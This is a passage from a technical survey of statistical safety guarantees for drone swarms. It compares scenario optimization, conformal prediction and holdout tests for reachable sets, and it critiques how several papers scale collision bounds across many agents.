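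The engineer can repair such a tube cheaply by keeping its shape and enlarging it by a single factor, fitted to a second batch of rollouts. That is a program with d = 1, so 1,375 fresh rollouts are enough for the 1% claim. (Dietrich and colleagues' comparison of 2026 shows that conformal prediction leads to the same sets.)

The 2025 paper shows why enlarging the set a little more can't guarantee that it covers every flight in high dimensions. Suppose the starting states fill a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and the violation can change by at most L per unit of distance. The failing states could form a smaller ball that takes up a fraction ε of the volume. Its radius is ε^(1/n), so the violation at its centre can reach L·ε^(1/n). The drones' joint state has 120 dimensions, so the violation can reach 0.96L when ε is 1%, and still 0.89L when ε is one in a million. More data therefore lowers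 ε but hardly shrinks the margin needed to guarantee every flight.

### From single moments to whole flights

Many of these results concern the state at one moment, but a collision can happen at any step. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (Pantazis and Chong, 2026) treats the whole trajectory as one sample. It takes the largest value of g over all steps, so a trajectory counts as outside if it leaves its set even once. Each trajectory also gets a slack variable ξᵢ ≥ 0, the amount by which it may fall outside, and the program minimizes the total size of the sets plus a penalty ρ on the slack. Increasing ρ widens the sets until they include nearly all the trajectories.

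After solving the optimization problem, the engineer counts the trajectories that touch or leave the sets. This number gives both a lower and an upper limit on the probability that a new trajectory leaves the sets at any step. Pantazis and Chong can also let each sampled trajectory shift by a small distance before fitting, which gives a bound for shifted distributions. They tested balls, ellipsoids and zonotopes on a system with two state variables and 25 steps, using up to 1,000 trajectories. The measured violation rate stayed below the upper limit in every case. Zonotopes were the tightest but needed more trajectories for the same guarantee. The test system is very small compared with a swarm, which would have 60 or more coordinates.

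Smith and colleagues study a learned policy for drone racing and fit one threshold per time step, a limit on how far two flights with nearby starting points drift apart. Each threshold is fitted with one free parameter (d = 1) and has its own ε. The proof then uses the same ε for a certificate that relies on all the thresholds at once, which treats a guarantee for one time step as a guarantee for the whole flight. Fitting the thresholds together, with one free parameter per step, would close this gap but require more samples.

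A tube for whole flights can be used to check many requirements without new simulations. *pacSTL* (Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) combines such tubes with signal temporal logic, which assigns each formula a number, its robustness, that is positive when the formula holds and grows with the safety margin. For each elementary condition, such as "the height is at most 1.5 m", it computes the lowest and highest robustness over the tube's set at each step, then combines these intervals according to the formula. Any flight that stays in the tube has a robustness within the final interval, so the tube's ε and β apply to the formula too.

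One test used a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within height limits and avoid moving and rotating fast at the same time. With 1,500 flights for fitting and 1,500 for testing, the tube's ε was 9.1%. The sets at single steps had ε values between 5.3% and 8.5%, so adding them up over the flight would have given more than 100%. The sum is so much larger because the same few flights tend to leave the tube at many steps.

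Bounding the formula's robustness directly, again with 1,500 flights for fitting and 1,500 for testing, gave an ε of only 2.2% and a narrower interval, because this method fits one quantity instead of a whole tube. But if the height limit changed, the direct method would have to evaluate every flight again, while the tube method would only have to repeat a 0.4-second calculation. The tube's bound was also pessimistic, since the robustness never left its interval in 150,000 further flights.

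### A learned safe set for three vehicles

*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) tests a safe set learned by a neural network. Three simulated cars drive in a plane at constant speed and collide if any two come within 0.25 units of each other. Each car has two position coordinates and a heading, so the state has nine dimensions, too many for grid-based methods, which become impractical beyond about five. For each starting state, the network estimates the smallest margin the cars would keep under the best possible steering. States whose estimated margin is above a chosen threshold form the safe set, but some of them still lead to a collision because the network makes errors.

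Lin and Bansal drew random starting states from the safe set, simulated the learned steering from each one, and counted the collisions. Their bound is the discarding formula with d = 1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶. Their earlier method allowed no collisions in the sample, so a few errors by the network forced it to shrink the set drastically. Allowing some collisions raised the safe volume from 0.56 to 0.81, an increase of 45%, but lowered the assured safety from 99.999% to 99.974%. The permitted share of unsafe starting states therefore rose about 26-fold, from 0.001% to 0.026%.

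At this sample size, the extreme confidence level raises the upper bound only slightly. In one example, 731 of 3,684,118 starting states led to a collision, a rate of 0.020%. The upper bound is 0.021% at 90% confidence and about 0.027% at β = 10⁻¹⁶. With β this small, the Bonferroni correction would keep the chance of any false bound across a million candidate sets to at most 10⁻¹⁰.

The experiment shows that sampling can check a learned safe set in a space too large for a grid, and the bound does not depend on the number of vehicles. The experiment does not test whether a network could learn a useful safe set for twenty drones. When Lin and Bansal retrained the network on simulated outcomes, the largest visible correction was for states in which one car is between the other two, and such arrangements are much more common among twenty drones than among three cars.

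The cars also had an easier task than the drones in the example. One learned function steered all three cars using their full joint state, with no disturbances, whereas each drone observes only two neighbours and is exposed to gusts. The 99.974% figure holds only for starting states drawn the same way as in the test.

An engineer also cannot build a guarantee for the swarm from results for three vehicles. Twenty drones contain 1,140 groups of three. If each group has a failure probability of 0.026%, these probabilities add up to about 30%, and even this figure assumes that three drones behave the same among seventeen others as they do alone.

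## How does conformal prediction build a reachable set?

Conformal prediction puts a margin around a forecast of the swarm's flight. The margin is wide enough to have contained most of the forecast's errors on earlier rollouts. The forecast can come from a neural network, a physical model or the flight plan. A poor forecast leads to a wide margin, but the coverage guarantee still holds. Engineers mostly use split conformal prediction, in which they build the forecast from one batch of rollouts and measure its errors on another.

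### The algorithm and its proof

1. Fit a predictor to a first batch of rollouts. Given a starting state, it returns a predicted flight.
2. Draw m fresh rollouts, called calibration rollouts, and give each a score that measures how far the flight strayed from its prediction.
3. Sort the scores and let q be the r-th smallest, where r = ⌈(m+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new starting state, predict the flight and inflate the prediction by q. The conformal set contains every flight whose score would be at most q.

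With 999 calibration rollouts and α = 0.05, r is 950. Suppose each rollout's score is the largest distance between a drone and its predicted position, taken over all twenty drones and all steps, and the 950th smallest score is 1.3 m. The conformal set is then a tube of radius 1.3 m around each predicted path, and all twenty drones stay inside their tubes for the whole flight with probability at least 95%.

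The proof needs only exchangeability. Write S₁, …, Sₘ for the calibration scores and Sₘ₊₁ for the score of the new rollout, and suppose that no two are equal. Since the joint distribution of the m+1 scores doesn't depend on their order, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to m+1. It is at most q exactly when it is among the r smallest of all m+1 scores, so

P(Sₘ₊₁ ≤ q) = r/(m+1) ≥ 1−α

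Ties can only raise this probability. In the example it is 950/1000, or exactly 95%. The argument does not depend on the number of drones, the length of the flight or the quality of the predictor. Scenario optimization uses the same argument about N+1 rollouts to bound the average risk, and here it is applied to one number per rollout.

The calibration rollouts must not have been used to train the predictor. Its errors are smaller on rollouts it was trained on than on a new flight, so calibrating on those rollouts would make q too small. There must also be enough calibration rollouts for r to be at most m, which means at least 19 at α = 0.05. With fewer, the only valid threshold is infinite.

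### One score for the whole flight

A tube of constant radius is wasteful, because forecasts are usually accurate to a few centimetres after one second and much worse after thirty. The remedy is to divide each error by its typical size at that step, which the engineer estimates from the training rollouts. Write p for a drone's actual position, p̂ for its predicted position and σₜ for the typical error at step t. The score is the largest scaled error over all drones i and all steps t:

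S = maxᵢ,ₜ ‖pᵢ,ₜ − p̂ᵢ,ₜ‖ / σₜ

If σₜ grows from 0.1 m after one second to 0.6 m at the end and q is 2.5, the tube's radius grows from 0.25 m to 1.5 m.

Because S is a maximum, S ≤ q exactly when every drone is within qσₜ of its predicted position at every step, so the coverage of S is also the coverage of the whole flight. Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, prove this as a lemma, with a separate scaling factor for each state variable at each step. This gives a single α for the entire flight and the entire swarm, which the argument from a tube to a collision bound requires. The scaling factors can be any positive numbers, as long as the engineer fixes them before calibration; a bad choice widens the tube but does not invalidate it.

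### A surrogate for all starting states

The tube described so far is for one flight from a known starting state, whereas a reachable set has to cover every allowed starting state. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference* (Hashemi, Qin and colleagues, 2023) goes from the tube to a reachable set by using a surrogate, a small neural network trained to imitate the whole closed loop.

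They first sample trajectories from a simulator and train a small network to predict the next state from the current one. Chained K times, it becomes the surrogate F, which predicts all K future states from the starting state. They then use a neural-network verifier to compute a set X̄ that provably contains F's prediction for every allowed starting state. The one-step networks have only three hidden layers of 20 or 32 neurons, but the chains are 50 to 200 steps long, and for the longest one the paper uses a faster algorithm that gives a looser set. Conformal prediction on fresh trajectories gives a box E of likely prediction errors, and the final set is

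X̄ ⊕ E = { x + e : x ∈ X̄, e ∈ E }

Every real trajectory equals its prediction plus an error. The prediction is always in X̄, and the error is in E with probability at least 1−α, so the real trajectory is in the final set with at least that probability.

The verifier only has to handle the surrogate, so the real policy can be any size. But the proof covers only the surrogate's predictions, and the guarantee on their errors is still only statistical. If the surrogate fails badly for some rare starting position, X̄ contains the wrong prediction for that position, and the real flight may lie outside the final set.

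The 2023 version calibrated each of the n state variables separately at each of the K steps and added up the risks. It did not yet use one score per trajectory. For a total risk of ε, each of the nK thresholds may fail with probability at most ε/(nK), which requires at least nK/ε − 1 calibration rollouts. For the twenty drones, with 120 variables and 300 steps, a risk of 1% would require at least 3,599,999 rollouts, compared with 99 for a single score.

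The paper's own quadcopter test did not fully meet this requirement. With 12 variables and 50 steps, it needed 59,999 calibration flights for a risk of 1%, but Hashemi and colleagues used 40,000, which is enough for a risk of about 1.5%. Their other two tests, a pair of cars with adaptive cruise control and a seven-variable model of enzyme activity, had enough data. Training each surrogate took two hours or more, while calibration and reachability together took about 13 seconds or less for the two vehicle systems and about three minutes for the enzyme model. For the vehicles, the paper plots the sets against 100,000 further trajectories but doesn't give the sets' volumes or measured coverage, so readers can judge the fit only by eye.

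### Reducing the size of the set

Valid sets are easy to obtain, so most later work tries to make them smaller. A network trained in the usual way, by minimizing the average squared error, can still make a few very large errors, and those errors determine q. In the 2024 work, Hashemi and colleagues therefore trained the surrogate to minimize the relevant quantile of the score, and learned the scaling factors at the same time.

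*PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2025) made two further changes. The 2024 surrogate was a single network that predicted the entire trajectory, and for long flights it became too large to train efficiently or verify exactly. The new version trains a separate small network for each segment of the flight, in practice each time step. Each network predicts its segment directly from the starting state, so errors don't build up from one prediction to the next, as they can in the chained surrogates of 2023.

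They also changed the error box. The earlier box was centred on zero error, with its sides parallel to the state axes. The new version shifts and rotates the box to fit the training errors, using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data varies most. The error along each rotated axis is divided by the largest training error on that axis, and the score is the largest of these ratios. The threshold still comes from fresh calibration rollouts.

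This rotation could help a swarm a great deal. A rotated box can have one axis for the error that two neighbours share, such as when a gust pushes the whole formation sideways, and another for the difference between their errors. If the two fly in line, 1 m apart, and their errors never differ by more than 0.2 m, the positions allowed by the box are at least about 0.8 m apart, however far the gust carries both. A tilted ellipsoid also captures shared motion, but each of its parameters increases the number of rollouts needed. With the rotated box, the engineer learns the directions from the training rollouts, where a mistake only makes the box larger, and calibrates a single number.

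Nobody in this line of work has tried it on a swarm. Hashemi and colleagues tested the 2025 method on a hovering quadcopter, a quadcopter flying to a series of goals, and a powertrain with 27 state variables. For the longest flight, they trained 451 networks and interpolated between them to cover 4,501 steps. On the hovering quadcopter, their plots show tighter sets than the 2024 method's. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rotated box, because the smaller networks also allowed an exact reachability computation instead of an approximate one.

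### Coverage on average and coverage of one set

The 95% in the proof is marginal coverage, which is an average over random draws of both the calibration rollouts and the new rollout. The engineer calibrates only once, and the coverage of the resulting set may be higher or lower than 95%.

How much it varies follows from a short calculation. Let F(s) be the probability that a new score is at most s, so the coverage of the set actually obtained is F(q). If the scores are independent and continuous, F turns them into m independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and F(q) is the r-th smallest of these. That quantity has a known distribution:

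F(q) ~ Beta(r, m+1−r)

With 999 calibration rollouts and α = 0.05, this is Beta(950, 50), with a mean of 95% and a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. About two in three calibration sets give a coverage between 94.3% and 95.7%, and 48% of them give less than the nominal 95%. (The marginal guarantee needs only exchangeable rollouts, while the Beta distribution requires independent ones.)

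With 10,000 calibration rollouts, the standard deviation of the coverage is at most half a percentage point whatever the value of α, and Hashemi and colleagues conclude in their 2024 paper that the guarantee is tight at every level. That is fair for a target of 95%, but it can mislead when the permitted risk is itself a small fraction of a percentage point. The 2025 quadcopter tests used a coverage target of 99.99% and 20,000 calibration rollouts, which makes q the second largest score. There is a 41% chance that the true risk exceeds the nominal 1 in 10,000. An engineer who wants 95% confidence can claim only that the risk is at most about 2.4 in 10,000.

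A PAC guarantee addresses this with a slightly larger threshold. The engineer leaves out only the k largest scores and sets the threshold q to the next score down. Here k is the largest number of failures in m rollouts for which the Clopper-Pearson bound is at most α. For 999 rollouts and α = β = 0.05, k is 38, so the threshold moves from the 950th smallest score to the 961st. The resulting set covers at least 95% of flights with 95% confidence.

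### Data-driven reachability with a PAC guarantee

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees*, build reachable sets with this stricter threshold. They use least squares to fit a linear model that predicts the next state from the current state and the control inputs. To score a trajectory, they run the model from the recorded starting state with the recorded inputs, without correcting it along the way. The score is the largest error in any state variable at any step, measured in standard deviations.

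The method computes sets for all starting states by pushing the whole starting set and all permitted inputs through the model, then widening the result at each step by the calibrated error. The noise can be unbounded, as Gaussian noise is. With α = β = 0.05, the method needs at least 59 calibration trajectories, whatever their length.

Their main test system was an abstract linear benchmark with five state variables, run for five steps, with 100 trajectories for training and 100 for calibration. They repeated the calibration 1,000 times to see how often the score's coverage fell below 95%. This happened in 44.2% of the repetitions with the marginal threshold (the fifth largest score) and in 3.7% with the PAC threshold (the second largest), as the formula predicts. Compared with the marginal threshold, the PAC threshold increased the volume of the set at the last step by 27% with 100 calibration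 trajectories, 6% with 1,000 and 3% with 5,000.

The sets contained nearly all of the 10,000 test trajectories, although only about 98% had scores below the threshold. A trajectory with a large error often stays in the set because the set also covers other starting states and inputs. Huang and colleagues shrank the volume almost sixfold by scoring each trajectory by its distance to the predicted set instead of to its own prediction. The smaller sets still covered 98.2% of ordinary test trajectories, but only 62.1% when every trajectory started at a corner of the starting set.

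They also compared their sets with those of an older method that encloses every model consistent with the data. Although the older method was given the true noise limit, its sets were 2.6 times larger on average for one kind of noise and 47 million times larger for another. Part of the difference arises because the older method makes a stronger guarantee, which covers every noise sequence within the limit. Two design choices account for much of the compactness of the new sets. Adding up one-step errors instead of scoring the accumulated error made the final set 11 times larger. Leaving out the scaling by standard deviations made it 554 times larger when one variable was much noisier than the rest.

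With a separate local model fitted for each step, the reachable sets for a nonlinear system with two state variables covered 99.96% of test trajectories on average.

The method would be hard to use for a 30-second flight. Its sets include every state the drone could reach under any permitted sequence of inputs, even sequences the policy would never choose. A drone that can accelerate at 2 m/s² in any direction could be 900 m from its starting point after 30 seconds, so the sets of all twenty drones would overlap. A surrogate of the whole closed loop avoids this problem because it learns what the policy does.

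The table lists the tests from the three papers that report them in detail. Every test with drones used a single drone. Only the cruise-control test had two vehicles, and its leader followed a fixed command, so only the follower reacted.

| Source | Test | Agents | State variables | Steps | Calibration rollouts | Target coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hashemi and colleagues, 2023 | Cruise control | 2 | 6 | 50 | 40,000 | 99% |
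| | Quadcopter | 1 | 12 | 50 | 40,000 | 99% |
| | Enzyme model | none | 7 | 200 | 160,000 | 99% |
| Hashemi and colleagues, 2025 | Hovering quadcopter | 1 | 12 | 100 | 20,000 | 99.99% |
| | Goal-reaching quadcopter | 1 | 12 | 4,501 | 20,000 | 99.99% |
| | Powertrain | 1 | 27 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 95% |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | Linear benchmark | none | 5 | 5 | 100 | 95%, with 95% confidence |
| | Nonlinear system | none | 2 | 5 | 100 | 95%, with 95% confidence |

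### Conformal, scenario and holdout guarantees

The PAC version of conformal prediction closely resembles scenario optimization. A scenario program with one free parameter also sorts one number per rollout, discards the k largest and uses the next one as its threshold, and the same condition determines k. In their work on the three cars, Lin and Bansal argued that split conformal prediction reduces to a scenario program in general, and presented their proof as the first to establish a strong link between the two fields. Dietrich and colleagues compared the two methods in 2026 and examined when they produce the same set. For a set of fixed shape whose size depends on one threshold, this happens whenever both methods keep the same number of samples.

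The comparison also corrects how Lin and Bansal's earlier paper chose α. For a fixed safe set, they found k unsafe starting states among N samples and set α to (k+1)/(N+1) so that the conformal formula would apply. But the conformal proof requires α to be fixed before anyone sees the scores, and this α depends on the scores through k.

Choosing α after seeing the rollouts can overstate a tube's coverage. Suppose 2% of flights leave a given tube, and the engineer tests it on 99 rollouts. With probability 0.98⁹⁹, or 13.5%, none of them leaves. The engineer would then set α to 1/100 and report 99% coverage for a tube that covers 98%. If the engineer had chosen α = 1% in advance, the algorithm would have moved the tube's boundary to the largest of the 99 scores, and the average coverage would be 99%.

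The safety figures for the three cars still hold after the correction, because the final formula behind them is also the Clopper-Pearson bound on the failure rate of a fixed set, which is valid for a count observed after the set is fixed. The conformal derivation fails, including its claim that the safe share of the set follows a Beta distribution, since that share is a single unknown number when the set is fixed in advance.

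In conformal prediction, the engineer chooses how many calibration rollouts to leave outside the set, and the calibration rollouts' scores then determine its size. In a holdout test, the engineer instead fixes the set first and counts how many rollouts leave it. The table shows this difference for 999 fresh rollouts.

| Method | Fixed in advance | Determined by the rollouts | Resulting claim |
|---|---|---|---|
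| Holdout | the set | how many rollouts leave it | if 38 leave, at most 5% risk with 95% confidence |
| Conformal, marginal | 49 rollouts outside | the size of the set | 5% risk on average |
| Conformal, PAC, or scenario with one parameter | 38 rollouts outside | the size of the set | at most 5% risk with 95% confidence |

An engineer can still use an observed count in a conformal bound, but the bound is then looser. With K samples the count can take K+1 values, so Dietrich and colleagues divide β by K+1 and require the bound to hold for all of them at once. They measured the effect on the Duffing oscillator, a chaotic system with two state variables, at β = 10⁻⁹. They first fitted an ellipsoid to 1,500 samples, then tested it on fresh samples and averaged over 50 trials. With 1,500 test samples, the holdout method bounded the risk at 0.0226 and the conformal method at 0.0280. With 15,000,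 the bounds were 0.0073 and 0.0084. The sets had almost the same area, 19.5 for the holdout method and between 19.1 and 19.7 for the conformal one. The difference between the bounds therefore comes from choosing the count afterwards, and an engineer can avoid it by fixing the count in advance, as Huang and colleagues do.

Another test compared conformal prediction with a one-parameter scenario program at a risk of 5%, again with β = 10⁻⁹. With 72,347 samples, the two methods gave nearly identical sets. With 1,047 samples, the conformal set was clearly smaller, because the conformal method left out 51 samples and the scenario program only six. The reason is that the conformal threshold here was the marginal one, which promises 95% only on average, while the scenario program guaranteed it with near certainty. (The scenario program was also more cautious than necessary, because its six discards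 came from a simplified formula. The exact condition would have allowed fifteen.)

Based on these results, Dietrich and colleagues recommend the holdout method for a tight bound on an existing set with few assumptions, and scenario optimization for fitting and certifying a set in one step. They consider conformal prediction useful for repairing a poor initial set when marginal coverage is enough. For a PAC guarantee, they prefer the one-parameter scenario program, which they say makes an equivalent adjustment with fewer samples.

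The advice on the holdout method is well supported, but the claim about fewer samples depends on the coverage the engineer requires. Keeping coverage between 94.5% and 95.5% required 72,347 samples. If coverage only has to be at least 95%, 405 samples are enough at the same confidence for either method, because both use the same formula. The set must then extend to the largest score, whereas more samples would let the engineer discard outliers and shrink it.

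For the twenty drones, the choice therefore depends mainly on whether the engineer already has a tube they want to keep. If its size is fixed, for instance by the width of the flight corridor, a holdout test shows how often flights leave the tube. If the engineer instead has a forecast and a required risk, a single calibrated threshold sets the tube's size.

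## What changes as the number of agents grows?

A swarm of n drones contains n(n−1)/2 pairs that could collide, so the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of drones. Twenty drones form 190 pairs, forty form 780 and a hundred form 4,950. The effect on a guarantee depends on how the engineer treats the pairs. Bounding each pair's risk and adding up the results takes more work with every added drone. Reducing each rollout to a single number avoids that extra work but reveals less about individual drones.

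### One threshold or 57,000

Suppose the engineer wants a conformal set that holds for all twenty drones during the whole flight, with α = 0.05. One way is to use the union bound, since the probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of the separate failure probabilities. Each of the 190 pairs gets its own threshold at each of the 300 steps, which makes 57,000 thresholds, and each may fail with probability 0.05/57,000, or about 8.8 × 10⁻⁷. A finite threshold at that level requires at least 1,139,999 calibration rollouts, while a single score for the worst pair and step requires at least 19.

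Research on robots that plan around moving obstacles often splits the error this way. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) and *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) both divide it by the number of time steps. The 2025 guarantee applies to one obstacle at a time, so a guarantee for all the obstacles in a scene would require dividing the error again.

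There are also options between the two extremes. The table gives the minimum number of calibration rollouts needed for a joint guarantee at α = 0.05.

| What gets its own threshold | Thresholds for 20 drones | Minimum rollouts, 20 drones | Minimum rollouts, 100 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair at every step | 57,000 | 1,139,999 | 29,699,999 |
| Every pair, whole flight | 190 | 3,799 | 98,999 |
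| Every drone, whole flight | 20 | 399 | 1,999 |
| The whole swarm, whole flight | 1 | 19 | 19 |

Nineteen rollouts give only marginal coverage, with a 5% chance that the set actually obtained covers less than 85% of flights. (Geometric closeness to the true reachable set is a separate matter, and there the worst-case number of samples grows exponentially with the number of agents.)

A single score always saves rollouts, but it makes the set much smaller only if errors tend to occur together. If all 57,000 errors were independent and followed the same distribution, the 95% quantile of the largest one would be almost the same as the threshold from the union bound. In a real flight, a drone that is off course at one step is usually still off course at the next, so there are far fewer separate chances to fail and the single threshold is lower. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using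 Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) found that the single score gave tighter regions than the union bound for both a simulated F-16 and ORCA, a collision-avoidance method, with a larger improvement for ORCA. The paper attributes the difference to the longer tails of the ORCA errors, because the union bound divides the allowed failure probability by the number of steps, which pushes each threshold far out into the tail.

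### What a single score hides

For collisions, a natural score compares predicted and actual distances. Write d for the actual distance between drones i and j at step t, d̂ for the predicted distance, and σ for the typical error of that prediction in the training rollouts. Then

S = maxᵢ<ⱼ,ₜ (d̂ᵢⱼ,ₜ − dᵢⱼ,ₜ) / σᵢⱼ,ₜ

If calibration gives q = 3, then with probability at least 95% every pair stays at least d̂ − 3σ apart at every step. If this lower limit is at least 0.5 m for every allowed starting state, the collision probability is at most 5%.

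Dividing by σ matters because otherwise the least predictable drone would set the margin for all the others. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis among Uncontrollable Dynamic Agents with Conformal Prediction*, build a normalised region of this kind over all agents and time steps, for a robot that moves among agents it doesn't control. They report that it makes the regions less conservative and uses the data more efficiently. (They also assume that the robot does not affect the other agents' behaviour, which is false for drones that adapt to one another.)

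Normalising can't remove every difference between pairs, because they all share the same q. Suppose 189 pairs would be safe with q = 2, but one pair occasionally meets violent turbulence and raises q to 6. Every pair's margin then triples, including that of two drones at opposite ends of a calm field. The threshold doesn't show which pair was responsible, but the engineer can find out by recording the worst pair in each rollout, which helps in redesigning the flight plan. A joint guarantee with a separate threshold for each pair would still need the 3,799 rollouts in the table.

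### Separate sets and shared gusts

Like the boxes in scenario optimization, separate reachable sets for each drone do not capture shared motion, and the space this wastes grows with the swarm. Suppose two neighbours plan to fly 3 m apart, and wind gives each a sideways error with a standard deviation of 1 m. If the wind pushes both in nearly the same way, with a correlation of 0.98 between their errors, the difference between the errors has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2 m. If the errors are normally distributed, the chance that the gap is below 2 m at a given moment is less than one in a million.

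Separate sets for the same two drones overlap widely. For all twenty drones to be inside their sets at that moment with probability 95%, the union bound gives each drone an error level of 0.25%, so each set extends about 3 m to either side. The neighbours' sets are then disjoint only if the drones fly more than 6 m apart. With a hundred drones, each set extends about 3.5 m to either side, and the required spacing grows to 7 m, even though the added drones don't change the gap between these two.

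Assuming that the agents behave independently hardly reduces this cost. Muthali, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reachability Calibration with Conformal Prediction*, calculate sets for the vehicles around a self-driving car. To keep the chance that any of N vehicles leaves its set below γ, they give each one the error level

α = 1 − (1−γ)^(1/N)

This formula assumes that the vehicles act independently, given the past. For N = 20 and γ = 0.05 it gives 0.256%, compared with 0.25% from dividing γ by 20. The gain is tiny, and drones that react to each other during the forecast violate the assumption. The method also requires a fixed N, so Muthali and colleagues consider only the N vehicles closest to the car.

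### Twenty trajectories are not twenty samples

A larger swarm records more trajectories per rollout, but the rollout still counts as one sample. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the wind alone determines the prediction error, so all twenty drones in a rollout have the same error. An engineer simulates one rollout, treats the twenty errors as twenty calibration samples, and sets the threshold to the largest, as the conformal formula prescribes for α = 0.05. Since the errors are identical, the threshold is that rollout's shared error. A new rollout has a larger error half the time, so the actual coverage is 50%, not the claimed 95%.

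The conformal proof fails here because the pooled trajectories and the new one are not exchangeable. The old trajectories were collected in groups of twenty, with the same weather within each group, and the new one comes from a different group. Swapping it with an old trajectory would therefore change the joint distribution.

In less extreme cases, if every pair of drones in a rollout has correlation ρ, a standard formula makes an average over n drones as informative as one over n/(1 + (n−1)ρ) independent drones. With ρ = 0.1, twenty drones are equivalent to about seven independent ones, and a swarm of any size is equivalent to at most ten. This number isn't safe to use in a confidence bound, because ρ is itself an estimate and correlation doesn't describe how extreme errors coincide.

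The safe approach is to compute one score per rollout. In *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025), each calibration trajectory contains all the agents, and its score is the largest prediction error over all agents and steps. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) also uses the largest deviation to build joint regions for several agents and steps. An engineer could instead score one randomly chosen drone from each rollout. These samples are valid, but they support a weaker guarantee that covers only a randomly chosen drone. At 95% coverage, an average of one drone in twenty may leave its tube on every flight.

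### Adding up pairs in a learned swarm

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, apply the union bound to a small swarm of learned policies. In the main experiment, five drones have 200 steps to capture three stationary targets on a 20-by-20 grid. At each step, a drone stays where it is or moves one cell, and it sends one of 128 possible messages to the drones within eight cells. Two drones collide if they occupy the same cell. (By this definition, two drones that swap cells have not collided.)

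The neural policies are too complex to check directly, so Farooq and Iqbal first trained a decision tree to imitate each one. They recorded 100,000 decisions and described each situation by 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target. The trees, which apply up to 15 yes-or-no tests per decision, chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of 20,000 new cases. Trees trained on the raw observations did so in only 78.2%.

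The next step is to translate the trees into models for PRISM, a program that computes probabilities in finite random systems. A joint model of all the drones would be very large, so each pair gets its own model, in which the other drones move at random with probabilities estimated from 1,000 separate rollouts. Adding up the pairs' collision probabilities gives a bound for the swarm. The check took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven.

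| Drones | Pairs | Sum over pairs | Comparison | Average per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.12% | 0.10%, direct check of the joint model | 0.040% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.3% | 0.2%, simulation of the networks | 0.030% |
| 7 | 21 | 0.41% | 0.38%, simulation | 0.020% |
| 10 | 45 | 1.35%, projected | none | 0.03%, assumed |

The five-drone swarm met all five safety requirements, including a 1% limit on collisions, but failed two of the other thirteen requirements. The drones captured all three targets in 43.8% of episodes instead of the required 50%, and they divided their roles less often than required.

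The sum over pairs equals the expected number of colliding pairs in a flight. It exceeds the probability of any collision only because some flights contain more than one colliding pair, so the gap should be small if collisions rarely come in groups. For seven drones, the data can't establish how small the gap is. The five-drone policies were validated with 10,000 episodes and five random seeds. If the seven-drone simulation was the same size, its 0.38% has a margin of error of about 0.12 percentage points, and the true probability could be above or below 0.41%.

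The validation provides a simpler guarantee than the trees. A collision rate of 0.2% in 10,000 episodes means about 20 collisions, which gives a Clopper-Pearson upper bound of 0.29% at 95% confidence. This bound applies to the original networks and requires neither trees nor pair models. (If the five seeds stand for five separately trained policies, it applies to their average.) Farooq and Iqbal also state that the safety results from the trees lie within the simulation's 95% intervals, but their own numbers don't support this. For the minimum-separation requirement, for example, the trees gave 97.2% and the networks 97.8%, a difference of 0.6 points when the margin was 0.29. The three safety errors they list are all on the cautious side.

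Their worst-case argument for seven drones contains a more serious mistake. They assume an error of at most 0.08 percentage points for each of the 21 pairs, which adds up to 1.68 points, and say this still leaves the total "well below the 1% safety threshold". But 1.68 is already above 1, and adding the estimated 0.41% gives 2.09%. The 0.08-point limit is also larger than any of the pair estimates, which range from 0.008% to 0.042%.

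The figure of 0.08 seems to come from a different quantity. When Farooq and Iqbal halved the number of rollouts used to model the other drones, the estimated collision probability for the whole swarm changed by 0.08 points. If that is the intended error, it doesn't need to be multiplied by the 21 pairs of drones, and the total stays below 0.5%. Even then, both estimates could differ from the true probability by more than 0.08 points. To stay under 1% with seven drones, the average error per pair would have to be below 0.028 points.

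The projection for ten drones also depends on the risk assumed for each pair. Farooq and Iqbal assume 0.03% and describe the resulting total of 1.35% as approaching the 1% limit, although it is above the limit. In their own results, the average risk per pair fell from 0.04% with three drones to 0.02% with seven. At 0.02%, the total for ten drones would be 0.9%, which is within the limit. The risk per pair may have fallen partly because episodes end once the drones have captured all the targets, which a larger team might do sooner. It could rise again when the grid becomes crowded. At 0.03% per pair, the bound would be 5.7% for twenty drones and almost 150% for a hundred.

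Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that their bounds are provably conservative. Their theoretical limit on the error from replacing networks with trees is the rate of disagreement times the number of steps, 0.021 × 200 = 4.2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The limit should arguably be five times larger, since any of the five drones may deviate. Farooq and Iqbal suggest replacing the estimated probabilities of the other drones' moves with confidence intervals, which they expect would raise the five-drone collision bound from 0.3% to about 0.8%.

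### What pairwise checks can miss

The union bound over pairs is valid for any kind of collision between drones, because a collision among many drones always includes two that touch. If an engineer counts each pair's collisions in rollouts of the complete swarm, the sum includes collisions caused by interactions with other drones. It can miss some of these if the engineer instead calculates each pair's collision probability from a model that omits or simplifies the other drones.

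A drone flying between two others that both drift inwards could avoid either one alone by moving away from it, but this would bring it closer to the other. Checking each pair separately would miss this conflict, because the drone can always escape a single neighbour. Lin and Bansal's largest visible correction for three cars also concerned a car between two others.

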